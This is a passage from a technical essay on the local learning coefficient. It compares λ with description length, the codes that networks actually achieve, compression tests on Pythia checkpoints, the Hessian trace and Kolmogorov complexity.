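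### The constant term

Comparing two models by λ log n alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose one has λ = 40 and a constant of 200 nats, and the other has λ = 50 and no constant. The first has the shorter code only when 10 log n exceeds 200, which requires more than about 490 million examples.

A constant of 200 nats is not extreme. Making a quadratic direction a hundred times more curved adds log 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the constant, so 87 such directions add about 200 nats.

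The constant can also be large and negative. If the receiver's prior is a Gaussian with variance 1 centered on w*, a quadratic direction with curvature h adds ½ log(1 + nh) nats to the description length. The regular model from earlier has 1,000 parameters, of which 10 have curvature 1, 90 have curvature 0.01 and 900 have curvature 0.00001. With a million examples, λ log₂ n is 9,966 bits, but the parameters actually add about 2,250. The 900 nearly flat directions add under 2 bits each because the data barely constrain them.

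The slope approaches λ much sooner than the total does. Going from one million to two million examples adds about 470 bits to this model's code, close to the 500 that λ predicts. With too little data, the code length depends on the whole range of curvatures. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2023) found something similar for linear models in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models*. Their measure of description length depends on the singular values of the input data and the amount of noise, not only on the parameter count.

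Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, give an experimental example of a code-length difference that is nearly constant in n. They superimposed three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of an image and always used the red digit as the label. They then trained the same convolutional network on the red channel, on red and green, or on all three, predicting each new example from the earlier ones. After 100,000 examples, the network that saw only red had a code about 300 nats shorter than the others. The others fell hundreds of nats behind in roughly the first 2,000 examples, and after that all three improved at almost the same rate, so the difference would not show in the coefficient of log n. Performance on held-out data after ordinary training gave no clear reason to prefer any of the three.

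### The estimate as a slope

The same distinction applies to the estimator. We can treat its pull towards w* as a Gaussian prior and nβ as the number of examples. The extra description length from not knowing the weights is then the negative logarithm of the average of exp(−nβ × excess loss) over this prior. Its derivative with respect to log(nβ) is nβ times the average excess loss of the samples, which is λ̂. With perfect sampling, the estimated LLC is therefore the rate at which this extra length grows at the chosen nβ, in bits per doubling of the data.

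An estimate of 300 for Pythia at nβ = 30 means the code is growing by about 300 bits per doubling when it covers the equivalent of 30 examples. Multiplying 300 by the logarithm of a billion assumes the same rate from the first example to the billionth. The rate probably varies, since Ji and colleagues' estimates for Pythia's components kept rising as the threshold fell. To get a code length, we would run the estimator at many values of nβ and add up the slopes, which statisticians call thermodynamic integration.

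Even this sum would not be the size of the trained network. The prior is centered on w*, so the receiver would need the trained weights before decoding anything.

### Paying for complexity

The tradeoff between loss and complexity can also be measured in bits. Urdshals and colleagues describe the term λ log n as an initial addition to the sender's message that is offset by a shorter encoding of the data when the dataset is large. In the earlier example of two minima whose losses differ by 0.001 and whose LLCs differ by 50, the better-fitting one takes about 1,000 more bits to specify at a million examples and 1,440 fewer bits to encode the data.

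In work cited by Urdshals and colleagues, researchers saw this trade-off in a small network that stores more features than it has units. The loss fell as the LLC rose, both with Bayesian updating on more data and with ordinary gradient training.

### Code lengths that networks achieve

Researchers can measure how well deep networks compress data without knowing λ. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, considered a sender who transmits the labels of an image dataset to a receiver who already has the images. They compared several codes on MNIST, with 60,000 labels, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000:

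| Code | MNIST (thousand bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with no model | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.28 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |
| Prequential, with switching | 4.05 | 34.6 |

The rows marked "over" count only the weights and leave out the labels. The random-subspace networks were also less accurate, at 90% on MNIST and 70% on CIFAR-10.

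Sending the weights directly gives a much longer code than using no model at all, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) calls such codes highly inefficient. Counting weights doesn't help either, because their precision also matters. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a network could in principle store a whole corpus in a single weight.

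The variational code gives each weight a probability distribution, so that unimportant weights need little precision. Its length is the divergence of these distributions from the prior, plus the average loss when the weights are drawn from them. Blier and Ollivier give its length on MNIST as 24.1 thousand bits in one table and 22.2 thousand in another.

In the prequential code, the receiver trains the same network on the labels received so far and uses it to decode the next block, so the sender does not transmit weights. Blier and Ollivier retrained from scratch each time the dataset roughly doubled. Large networks do badly on the first few blocks, and on CIFAR-10 Blier and Ollivier's best network needed 5,000 labels before its total code became shorter than the uniform code. Switching to whichever model does best on each block reduced this problem and saved about 11,000 bits.

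The regular formula gives a length far from these. The CIFAR-10 network whose weights take 428 million bits has about 13 million weights, so (d/2) log₂ n would be about 104 million bits. The prequential code takes 45,300 bits, including the labels, though for a different network. Blier and Ollivier say that the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes agree up to a constant only under conditions that deep networks usually do not meet.

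We can convert the prequential lengths into a rough coefficient. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes the area between the learning curve and its final level as the description length of the final model. If the excess loss after k examples is λ/k, that area is λ log n. Dividing the whole MNIST code by log₂ n gives about 260, and dividing the best CIFAR-10 code gives about 2,200. These figures include both the poor early predictions and the loss that remains after training, but they are still thousands of times smaller than d/2 for a network with ten million weights or more. They are of the same order as the learning capacities that Chen and colleagues measured for image networks. The conversion depends on the training method, and *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) accepts the area as a measure of model complexity only when prequential coding compresses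 the data and model together well.

Bornschein and colleagues later greatly shortened the codes for several image datasets by training continuously, replaying earlier examples and adjusting the network's confidence as new data arrived. A better training procedure can therefore shorten the code without changing the architecture, whereas λ does not depend on the training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the prequential length as the information in a dataset relative to a particular learning algorithm. The receiver also needs the training program, and *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the program's length as a separate term.

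None of these results measures the Bayesian code, the code that λ log n describes. The variational code is always at least as long as the Bayesian one with the same prior. Blier and Ollivier could not tell whether the variational code's poor results came from imperfect optimization, from distributions too simple to match the posterior, or from the Bayesian code itself being long.

Random labels can test whether an estimated LLC measures the information in a network's weights. Ordinary training can fit random MNIST labels, although Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels can be compressed. When they trained with the variational code instead, the weights stored no information and the code length settled at 199,000 bits, the length of the uniform code. If a network predicts all 60,000 random labels correctly, its weights must contain nearly all of those bits. For λ log₂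 n alone to account for them, λ would have to be about 12,600. If the estimated LLC of such a network were in the hundreds, multiplying it by log₂ n would miss most of the information in the weights.

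## Does the estimate predict how far a network can be compressed?

We can store a network in fewer bytes by rounding its weights to a coarse grid. If the LLC measures how precisely the data determine the weights, a network with a higher LLC should tolerate less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues derived a formula for this relationship and tested the idea on Pythia checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed a finer grid. However, the formula cannot explain the size of this effect, and the effect's direction has other possible explanations.

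### From volume to bits per weight

Suppose we round each of d weights to a grid with spacing h. Each grid point stands for a cell of nearby weight settings whose volume is proportional to h^d. If the whole cell around w* lies inside the region where the excess loss is below ε, rounding w* raises the loss by less than ε.

Urdshals and colleagues substitute an easier condition, which they call a "surrogate" for this one: the cell must have no more volume than the low-loss region. They use the volume law without its constant factor, so the condition is

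h^d ≤ ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

If each weight can take about n_q values, h is about 1/n_q. When m = 1, the coarsest grid that meets the condition needs

b* = log₂ n_q = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

bits per weight. The whole network then needs λ log₂(1/ε) bits, which has the same form as the cost of naming a distribution in their two-part code. For a regular model and a tolerance of one millionth, the formula gives about 10 bits per weight. For a network of the same size with a λ ten times smaller, it gives 1 bit.

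### A small cell can still stick out

Urdshals and colleagues describe this argument as less formal than their theorem about code length. The argument's weak step is the assumption that a cell fits inside the low-loss region if it has less volume than the region, because a cell with less volume can still extend outside it.

In a model with two weights and excess loss w₁², λ = ½ and the second weight does not affect the loss. The excess loss stays within a tolerance ε on a strip that extends √ε to either side of the line w₁ = 0. If both weights have a range of length 1 and ε is one millionth, the formula gives 5 bits per weight, or a spacing of about 0.03. A square cell with sides of that length has half the area of the strip but is about 16 times as wide. Rounding can shift w₁ by up to 0.016 and raise the loss by as much as 0.00025, about 250 times the tolerance.

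To stay within the tolerance, the spacing has to be about √ε, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. A uniform grid uses as many bits for the free weight as for the other one, so the total is log₂(1/ε), or about 20 bits, which is twice what the formula gives.

In larger models, the steepest direction also limits the size of a cell that fits. If the loss has positive curvature in even one direction, the cell's width must be proportional to √ε, and a guarantee takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight plus a constant, whatever the value of λ.

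A grid that used no bits for w₂ would reduce the total to what λ suggests. In a real network, though, the flat directions usually combine many weights, so we cannot exploit them by dropping individual weights from the grid.

The volume condition would suit a quantizer that could search the grid for a low-loss point. If we place a grid at random, the average number of grid points inside the low-loss region equals the region's volume divided by the volume of a grid cell. So when the region has more volume than a cell, it contains at least one grid point on average. Rounding each weight to its nearest value doesn't involve searching for such a point, and a network with a billion weights has too many grid points for anyone to search them all.

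### Rounding Pythia's weights

Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at training steps from 2,000 to 90,000. Training ran for 143,000 steps, but they left out the later checkpoints because the original runs appeared to become unstable.

Their main method limits every weight to the range from −m to m and rounds it to the nearest of n_q − 1 evenly spaced values, including zero and both ends of the range. With m = 0.5 and n_q = 16, the spacing is 0.07. A smaller m gives a finer grid but cuts off the largest weights, so they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss after rounding.

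For each checkpoint they then found the critical n_q, the smallest n_q that keeps the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. They chose this tolerance because the curves of loss against n_q bend near that point, and other tolerances gave similar results. The tolerance is large, since an increase of 0.5 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 39%.

In each model, the critical n_q rose with the estimated LLC. Urdshals and colleagues fitted straight lines to this relation over selected ranges of checkpoints, with an R² of 0.98 or more, but gave no rule for choosing the ranges. Leaving out points after seeing the curve can make almost any smooth relation look straight, so the R² values are weaker evidence of a linear relation than they appear.

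They also tried five other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights, which the table lists below the main method:

| Method | Measure of tolerance | How it changed as λ̂ rose | Failures and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, fitted range | Critical n_q | Rose, linearly over selected checkpoints | Algorithm failed at step 90,000 for the 14M and 70M models |
| Rounding, range set by the largest weight | Critical n_q | Rose, with worse linear fits | Step 90,000 of the 14M model |
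| Factorization | Critical compression fraction | Mostly rose, but levelled off late in training for the 6.9B model | Step 90,000 of the 14M model |
| Noise of equal size on every weight | Critical noise level | No simple pattern | Step 90,000 of the 14M model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Critical noise level | Mostly fell | Step 90,000 of the 14M model |
| Removing random attention heads | None | Not compared, because the curves were too rugged | None |

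If the largest weight sets the range, a single unusually large weight coarsens the grid for all the others. This probably explains some of the worse fits. Urdshals and colleagues suggest another reason, that the fitted range gives a better probe of the loss close to w*.

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones by keeping only its largest singular values. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has about a million entries, and keeping 128 singular values reduces that to about 262,000 numbers. Urdshals and colleagues factorized some of the layers, but never the first, the last or any two in a row. They also did not factorize the large matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. In the smallest models, those matrices hold most of the weights, so the compression fraction (the share of parameters that remain) never fell far below 1. For the 6.9B model late in training, the loss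 curve bends where the loss has risen by 1 to 1.5 nats, well above the tolerance of 0.5. This may be why the critical fraction levelled off.

In the pruning test, they set the weights of randomly chosen attention heads to zero, retrained the rest of the model for 1,000 steps at a tenth of the original learning rate, and recorded the lowest training loss during those steps. This is a different kind of test because retraining moves the other weights away from w*, and the lowest of 1,000 noisy losses depends partly on luck.

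The checkpoint they excluded most often, step 90,000 of the smallest model, had a very large estimated LLC, which they attributed to unstable training. They may be right, but they excluded it because of its value on the variable being tested. If that checkpoint had also been unusually hard to compress, it would have been some of the best evidence for a link between the LLC and compressibility.

### The line and its slope

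Urdshals and colleagues describe the straight line as "expected" from their formula, and they say in their introduction that the estimate is linearly related to compressibility in bits. However, their results and figure captions describe fits to the critical n_q, and the number of bits is the logarithm of n_q. The formula makes the number of bits linear in λ, so n_q should grow exponentially with λ.

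We can't tell which is right from the shape of the curve. If the critical n_q rose linearly from 10 to 20 with the estimate, a straight line would also fit its logarithm with an R² of about 0.99.

At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula reduces to b* = λ/d. Since λ cannot exceed d/2, the formula predicts that no network needs more than half a bit per weight, but the coarsest grid that the rounding method allows has n_q = 4, or 2 bits per weight. For a model with a billion weights and an estimated LLC of 300, the formula gives 0.0000003 bits per weight.

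The formula's predictions for differences between checkpoints are just as inaccurate. Doubling n_q adds one bit per weight, which by the formula requires λ to rise by d, twice its largest possible value. The estimates for Pythia are in the hundreds, so by the formula no difference between them could visibly change n_q. The formula also implies that the slope of the bits against λ is about 500 times smaller for the 6.9B model than for the 14M model. Urdshals and colleagues report how well a line fits the data for each model, but do not test whether the slopes vary in this way.

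The formula is meant for small tolerances, and 0.5 nats is not small. If we count a whole context of 2,048 tokens as one example, as Urdshals and colleagues prefer in their theory, the tolerance is about 1,000 nats and the formula gives a negative number of bits.

It also omits the constant in the volume law. In a regular model, making the loss a hundred times more curved in every direction adds about 3.3 bits per weight to the description length. At any practical tolerance, the omitted term can be much larger than the one containing λ.

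The theory therefore did not predict the line. It did predict that compressibility should fall as the LLC rises, and Urdshals and colleagues observed this, but we would also expect it without the theory.

### Training time as a common cause

The critical n_q and the estimated LLC both rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues plotted the critical n_q against the training step and against the estimated LLC, and the curves looked similar. They say this is expected because the estimate increases with the training step. Within one model, the LLC axis is therefore close to a relabelled time axis. Any other quantity that rose steadily during training, such as the total size of the weights in many networks, could produce a similar plot.

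Studies that did not use the LLC have also found that more training makes models harder to quantize. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding a model after training does more damage if the model was trained on more data. Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, found the same, and found that rounding damages larger models less than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens. Urdshals and colleagues note that when the largest weight sets the range, their rounding method is equivalent to the one Kumar and colleagues used.

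The estimated LLC adds information about compressibility only if it predicts the critical n_q better than the number of training tokens and the size of the model do. Researchers could test this by comparing changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If the estimate rises unusually fast over some interval, the critical n_q should too.

Ji and colleagues show how much such an adjustment can matter. They compared the curvature of each component in the billion-weight Pythia model with how much the model's predictions changed when they removed that component. Across training, the median rank correlation was 0.59. It fell to 0.15 after they adjusted for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. When they compared changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.51. But changes in a component's curvature correlated almost as well, at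 0.50, with the typical change in the effect of removal across all components, so most of the remaining relation was a trend shared by the whole model.

The smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 70 million weights, could provide a better test than the large ones because their estimated LLC did not rise smoothly during training. If the critical n_q rose and fell at the same steps as the LLC, training time alone would be a poor explanation for the match.

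### The Hessian trace as an alternative

Another possibility is that both measurements mainly reflect the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. We can calculate what this would imply by assuming a quadratic loss, but nobody has measured the trace on the same checkpoints to test it.

When we round a weight to a grid with spacing h, the error is roughly uniform between −h/2 and h/2, so its variance is h²/12. If the errors in different weights are independent and T is the trace, the average increase in loss is

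½ × (h²/12) × T = h²T/24

With the rounding method above, the spacing is 2m/(n_q − 2). Setting the increase equal to ε gives

critical n_q = 2 + m √(T/(6ε))

The estimated LLC also depends on T. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature far below the threshold γ/(nβ) contributes about nβ/(2γ) times its curvature. If all the curvatures are far below the threshold, then

λ̂ ≈ (nβ/(2γ)) T

At the settings used for Pythia, the estimate is 0.05 times the trace T, so an estimate of 100 would mean a trace of about 2,000. If m were 0.5, the critical n_q would then be about 15, or roughly 4 bits per weight. That precision is realistic for a quantized language model, but the values given by the formula in λ/d are not.

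By the same calculation, the critical n_q would grow as the square root of λ̂ with m fixed, but the fits could still look straight. A straight line fitted to a square root would have an R² of about 0.998 if λ̂ doubled over the fitted range, and 0.99 if it quadrupled.

The trace can change without any change in λ. Consider a model with two weights and the excess loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function and have the same LLC, but the second is steeper:

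| | (1, 1) | (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trace T | 2 | 16.1 |
| λ̂ with a threshold of 10 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Grid spacing for an average loss increase of 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

At (4, ¼), the estimated LLC is higher and the weights need a finer grid, so the two measurements agree. But λ is the same in both columns, so it doesn't account for either difference. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) calls the Hessian's rank more principled than its trace, because the rank gives a lower bound on the LLC. In its experiments, however, the trace reflected the development of structure in the model better than the estimated rank did.

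### Evidence about the trace

Ji and colleagues' measurements show when the approximation λ̂ ≈ (nβ/(2γ))T holds. With each weight measured in units of its typical size, the estimates for the components of the fully trained billion-weight model stayed close to the values calculated from the trace T while nβ/γ was below about 10, and began to fall short near 100. At 1,000 the typical estimate was 58% of the calculated value, and at a million it was 4%.

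In the same units, Urdshals and colleagues' settings come to about 175, assuming a typical weight of about 0.024, the value implied by Ji and colleagues' calculation of localization strengths. Under the quadratic approximation, an estimate for one component at these settings would therefore mostly reflect the sum of curvatures, and only slightly the number of directions. The shortfall should be larger for a whole model, because some components constrain the same directions. When Ji and colleagues estimated the eight heads of the first layer together, the result was 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates.

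The clearest evidence against the trace comes from Urdshals and colleagues' experiment with noise of equal size on every weight. For noise with standard deviation σ, the average increase in loss is ½σ²T, so the critical σ depends only on the trace T. If λ̂ were proportional to the trace, doubling λ̂ should have lowered the critical σ by about 29%. The actual relation had no such simple form. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the size of the weights during training complicated it, but on a quadratic loss the size of the weights would matter only if it changed the trace.

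Noise proportional to each weight behaved more as they expected. In the two-weight example, it raises the loss by the same amount at (1, 1) and (4, ¼), because the loss is steeper along the smaller weight, which receives less noise. It therefore avoids some of the dependence on units that affects rounding and the trace, so its relation with λ̂ is harder to attribute to the trace alone.

Ji and colleagues' measurements over training are also hard to reconcile with a simple trace explanation. The trace for each component fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again late. But the estimated LLCs of most Pythia models rose throughout the period that Urdshals and colleagues studied. The conflict may be small, because Ji and colleagues' analysis of the late rise begins at step 8,000 and could overlap with much of that period. They also measured the trace on bracket completion,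 while Urdshals and colleagues used ordinary text.

Ji and colleagues then compared the trace with LLC estimates from sampling chains that let the weights move far from w*. After adjusting for the training step and other factors, they found almost no correlation between the two (median −0.07). When they also adjusted for the trace, they found a correlation of 0.50 between the estimates and the quartic part of the loss. Ji and colleagues used different settings from Urdshals and colleagues, but both groups' settings let the weights move by more than the weights' typical size.

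The quadratic approximation is doubtful at these distances. When Ji and colleagues let the weights of a single MLP vary by about 40% of their typical size, some estimates exceeded the quadratic value by up to 44%. They found the approximation accurate in a region that allowed a change of at most 0.02 nats. The rounding tolerance is 25 times that, and the excess loss of the sampled Pythia models is even larger.

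The trace also has limits as a measure of how flat a minimum is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) tracks it alongside the LLC in networks that start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, and treats it only as a proxy for average local curvature. Upward and downward curvatures cancel in the trace, so the loss x² − y² has a trace of zero although it is not flat. Curvatures could also cancel at a checkpoint from the middle of training, which may have many downward directions.

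So the trace could explain the size of the critical n_q, and perhaps part of its relation with λ̂, but is unlikely to explain all of the results. λ̂ and the critical n_q may both depend on larger-scale features of the loss that neither the trace nor the asymptotic exponent captures.

### What the compression tests confirm

Urdshals and colleagues also claim, more modestly, that compressibility provides an independent check on LLC estimates for large models. This claim is better supported than the formula. Rounding the weights and measuring the loss requires no sampling, temperature or localization strength. If the sampler had returned mostly noise, the estimates would not have correlated with the critical n_q across so many checkpoints. Several ways of damaging the weights gave a similar ordering, so the result is unlikely to depend on one rounding method.

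The check does not show that λ̂ is close to λ. Multiplying every estimate by a thousand would leave the R² of each line unchanged, so estimates in the hundreds could be far too small and the lines would fit equally well. Nor does the check show that singular structure causes the relation, since a regular model whose curvature increased during training could produce the same plot. The two measurements use independent methods, but they measure similar things, because both disturb the weights and record how much the loss rises. No other group appears to have published a replication of the compression tests.

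An experiment on a single checkpoint could separate the explanations with training time held fixed. Each attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later multiplies the result by an output matrix. If we double the value matrix, along with any bias added to its output, and halve the output matrix, the network computes the same function and its true LLC stays the same. If λ̂ and the critical n_q both changed with the scaling factor, both would depend on the scale of the weights, which λ does not. If both stayed nearly constant, it would be harder to attribute their agreement across checkpoints to how the network is parameterized.

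## Simplicity relative to a model and the length of a program

In computer science, the strictest measure of description length is the length of a program. The codes described so far omit part of the description, because the sender and receiver already share the network's architecture and the LLC concerns only the weights. A low LLC could mean that the network computes a simple function, but the theory guarantees only that the function is easy to represent in this particular architecture.

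### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A function that returns its input unchanged takes a few characters in most programming languages. A random lookup table that assigns one of 256 values to each of 256 inputs takes about 2,048 bits, because almost no such table can be computed by a program much shorter than a list of its entries.

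The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. We can run a program written in one language on a machine built for another by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program. This is called the invariance theorem. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop.

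The LLC depends much more heavily on the choice of model. A 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 has a learning coefficient of 42 in a linear network with ten hidden units, but 18 in one with two hidden units. Lau and colleagues therefore distinguish "model-independent complexity", such as Kolmogorov complexity, from "model complexity", which includes the LLC. They describe it as the information needed to nudge a given model towards particular weights and away from others.

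### Skalse's objection

Trained neural networks often seem to learn simpler functions than they need to. A tempting explanation, based on the free energy, is that the posterior concentrates where λ is low, and low λ means the function is simple.

In 2023 Joar Skalse objected that this argument is circular. λ is low when low-loss weights fill a large volume of the network's own parameter space, so if "simple" just means "low λ", the argument amounts to saying that a network tends to learn the functions it is inclined to learn. To avoid this, one would have to show that functions with low λ are also simple by a standard that does not refer to the network, such as program length.

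Lau and colleagues concede that a bias towards low LLC cannot on its own explain a bias towards simple functions, since a different model could have different biases and a different LLC for the same task.

### A lookup table that is easier than the identity

To show how far the two notions can diverge, Lau and colleagues built a model with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

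Here f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1 and f₂ at w = 0. To find both exponents, we take squared error as the loss and assume that the mean squared difference between f₁ and f₂ is 1.

If the true function is f₂, the model's error is w⁸(f₁ − f₂), so the excess loss is w¹⁶. This is below ε when w is below ε^(1/16), which gives λ = 1/16.

If the true function is f₁, the excess loss is (1 − w⁸)². When w = 1 − u for a small u, 1 − w⁸ ≈ 8u, so the excess loss is about 64u². This is below ε when u is below √ε/8, which gives λ = 1/2.

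At a tolerance of one millionth, 42% of the possible weights are close enough to the lookup table and only 0.0125% are close enough to the identity, so specifying the weight takes 1.2 bits for the table and 13 bits for the identity. The expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner is about λ/n, so the identity also takes eight times as many examples to learn to the same accuracy.

The 2,048 bits of the table are part of the formula for the model, which the sender and receiver share before any message is sent. If we swap f₁ and f₂ in the formula, the two exponents swap as well, although neither function has become simpler or more complicated.

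Program length and λ also belong to different terms of the code length. Suppose a prior gives fixed probabilities to a list of programs that have no adjustable numbers. Specifying the right program then takes a fixed number of bits, however much data there is, so λ, the coefficient of log n, is zero. The program's length is part of the constant term.

### Simple versus short

Even a program with a low λ is not necessarily short. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) argues that the Bayesian bias towards low λ includes a bias towards programs that tolerate errors while they run. Error correction usually makes a program longer.

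His example is a machine that reads its instructions unreliably. The model's parameters are the probabilities of misreading each instruction, and the error-free program is the point where they are all zero. The machine makes a new random draw each time it reads an instruction, so it can misread an instruction once and read it correctly the next time.

Suppose a program of 20 instructions answers yes or no, and misreading any instruction during a run makes the answer wrong. If the instructions have small misreading probabilities w₁, …, w₂₀, a run fails with probability of about p = w₁ + … + w₂₀. Suppose also that the loss grows as p². The loss is then below ε only if every wᵢ is below about √ε, so the volume of the region with loss below ε scales as ε^(20/2) and λ = 10.

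A longer program can run the same 20 instructions three times and take a majority vote. The answer is wrong only if at least two runs fail, which happens with probability about 3p². The loss is then proportional to p⁴, so each wᵢ can be as large as about ε^(1/4). The 20 instructions therefore contribute 5 to λ instead of 10.

The vote needs instructions of its own. If it takes six, and misreading any of them spoils the answer, each adds ½:

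| Program | Instructions | λ |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 20 | 10 |
| Three runs and a vote | 26 | 8 |
| Three stored copies and a vote | 66 | 18 |

The second program is longer, but its λ is lower by 2. With a million examples, this difference multiplies the program's posterior weight by about n², or a trillion, if we ignore the constant terms. The advantage would disappear with more than ten voting instructions.

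The third program stores three separate copies of the instructions, each with its own misreading probabilities. This also corrects errors, and each instruction contributes only ¼ to λ. But there are now 60 instructions, so together they contribute 15, more than the original 10. In this example, redundancy lowers λ when the machine reuses the same instructions and raises it when the program stores extra ones.

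Murfet's essay shows that an instruction symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) to λ if the program tolerates s misreadings of it. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, give a tighter bound of 1/(2(s + 1)) per parameter. For one tolerated error, this lowers the bound from ⅓ to ¼, which is the value in the example.

### Turing machines in a continuous space

This line of work began with an attempt to place ordinary programs inside a statistical model. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a table of rules that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for each combination of internal state and tape symbol. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) replaced each entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries. Ordinary programs are then isolated points in a continuous space, where λ is defined.

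With N symbols and M states, the space has MN(M + N) dimensions. Clift and colleagues proved that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c

where c is the smallest product of states and symbols among the machines that solve the task. They use c as their version of Kolmogorov complexity. If the space has room for ten symbols and ten states, the regular baseline is 1,000. A task that needs only three symbols and two states has a λ of at most 60.

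A short solution therefore guarantees a low λ. The theorem gives no lower bound on λ, so it does not show that a low λ implies a short solution. Clift and colleagues call λ more refined than program length because it depends on how a program uses its symbols and states as well as on how many it has.

Clift and colleagues also estimated λ for the task of deciding whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. The model had 30 parameters, so the regular baseline was 15, and the estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1. The estimates tended to fall as the longest allowed input grew from seven letters to ten, although the same short program solves the task at every length. The standard deviations were between 1 and 3.5, and they describe the estimates as rough.

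Murfet and Troiani connect λ to how individual programs work. They mix a little random guessing into both the true answers and the model's answers, which makes the loss comparable to the average squared probability of a wrong answer. They prove that counts of the misreading patterns that flip the program's output determine every coefficient in the power series of that average. In the matrix of second derivatives, the entry for instructions i and j is twice the average, over inputs, of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x), where gᵢ(x) is the number of ways that a single misreading of instruction i can make the answer to input x wrong.

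The pattern of entries in the Hessian therefore reflects the program's structure. If a program handles two kinds of input with separate sets of instructions, no input has a non-zero count for both sets, so the second derivatives that link the two sets are zero.

Murfet and Troiani analyzed a program for the same A-detecting task, run for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. In 24 of the 30 directions, no single misreading changed any answer. The other six gave only four independent directions with curvature. Restricting errors to the 24 harmless directions gives λ of at most 6, half the regular baseline of 12.

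If every entry can go wrong, a misreading at the last step can change the final answer, and no later step can repair it. The bound for error-correcting programs therefore applies only when errors are restricted to a chosen set. Murfet and Troiani say that adding error-correcting instructions may or may not lower λ, depending on which errors are permitted. The same is true of the voting instructions in the earlier example.

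These results also show a basic difference between λ and Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of its shortest program, whereas λ depends on the particular implementation, so two programs that give identical answers can have different values of λ. The posterior can then favour one of them, even though no input-output data could distinguish them. Murfet and Troiani call this view "structural Bayesianism".

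However, λ for a program can depend on the machine that runs it. Murfet and Troiani describe a machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Errors in the skipped part then have no effect, so λ changes even though the program is the same. They say that no existing theory limits how much λ can vary between machines, and that it is unclear what an invariance theorem for λ could state.

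### Kolmogorov complexity for transformers

Other researchers have tried to give transformers a measure of description length with the guarantees of Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, start from two-part codes. They call a two-part code universal if, on every dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than that of any other two-part code. The shortest message then has the length, up to a constant,

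min over f of [K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X, f)]

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function f, and the second term is the length of the labels Y encoded with f.

No single transformer can achieve this, because it has finitely many layers and a finite context. Shaw and colleagues prove that a family of transformer encoders can approach it as the number of layers and the context length grow. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter for a Turing machine, and a sequence of learned tokens placed before the input holds the program. They choose a prior under which a program of length |z| takes |z| bits to encode and every other setting of the weights has probability zero.

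That prior is useless for gradient training, so a second theorem replaces it with mixtures of Gaussians, which gives a differentiable objective with the same kind of guarantee. The proof requires the layers to share weights and groups of weights to share a prior. Without this sharing, the description length could grow with the size of the network even if the program stayed the same.

Both theorems concern the best possible weights, and training may not find them. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones:

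| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy in length-generalization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective correctly ranked the hand-built solution far ahead, but training from random weights ended at one about 3,200 times longer.

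The theorems do not show that λ is a Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw and colleagues get their guarantee by choosing which weights have high prior probability, whereas λ is the same for every smooth prior that is positive near the solution. Their result shows that transformers can support a measure based on program length, but it does not show that the volume of low-loss weights provides one.

### Could the two agree for neural networks?

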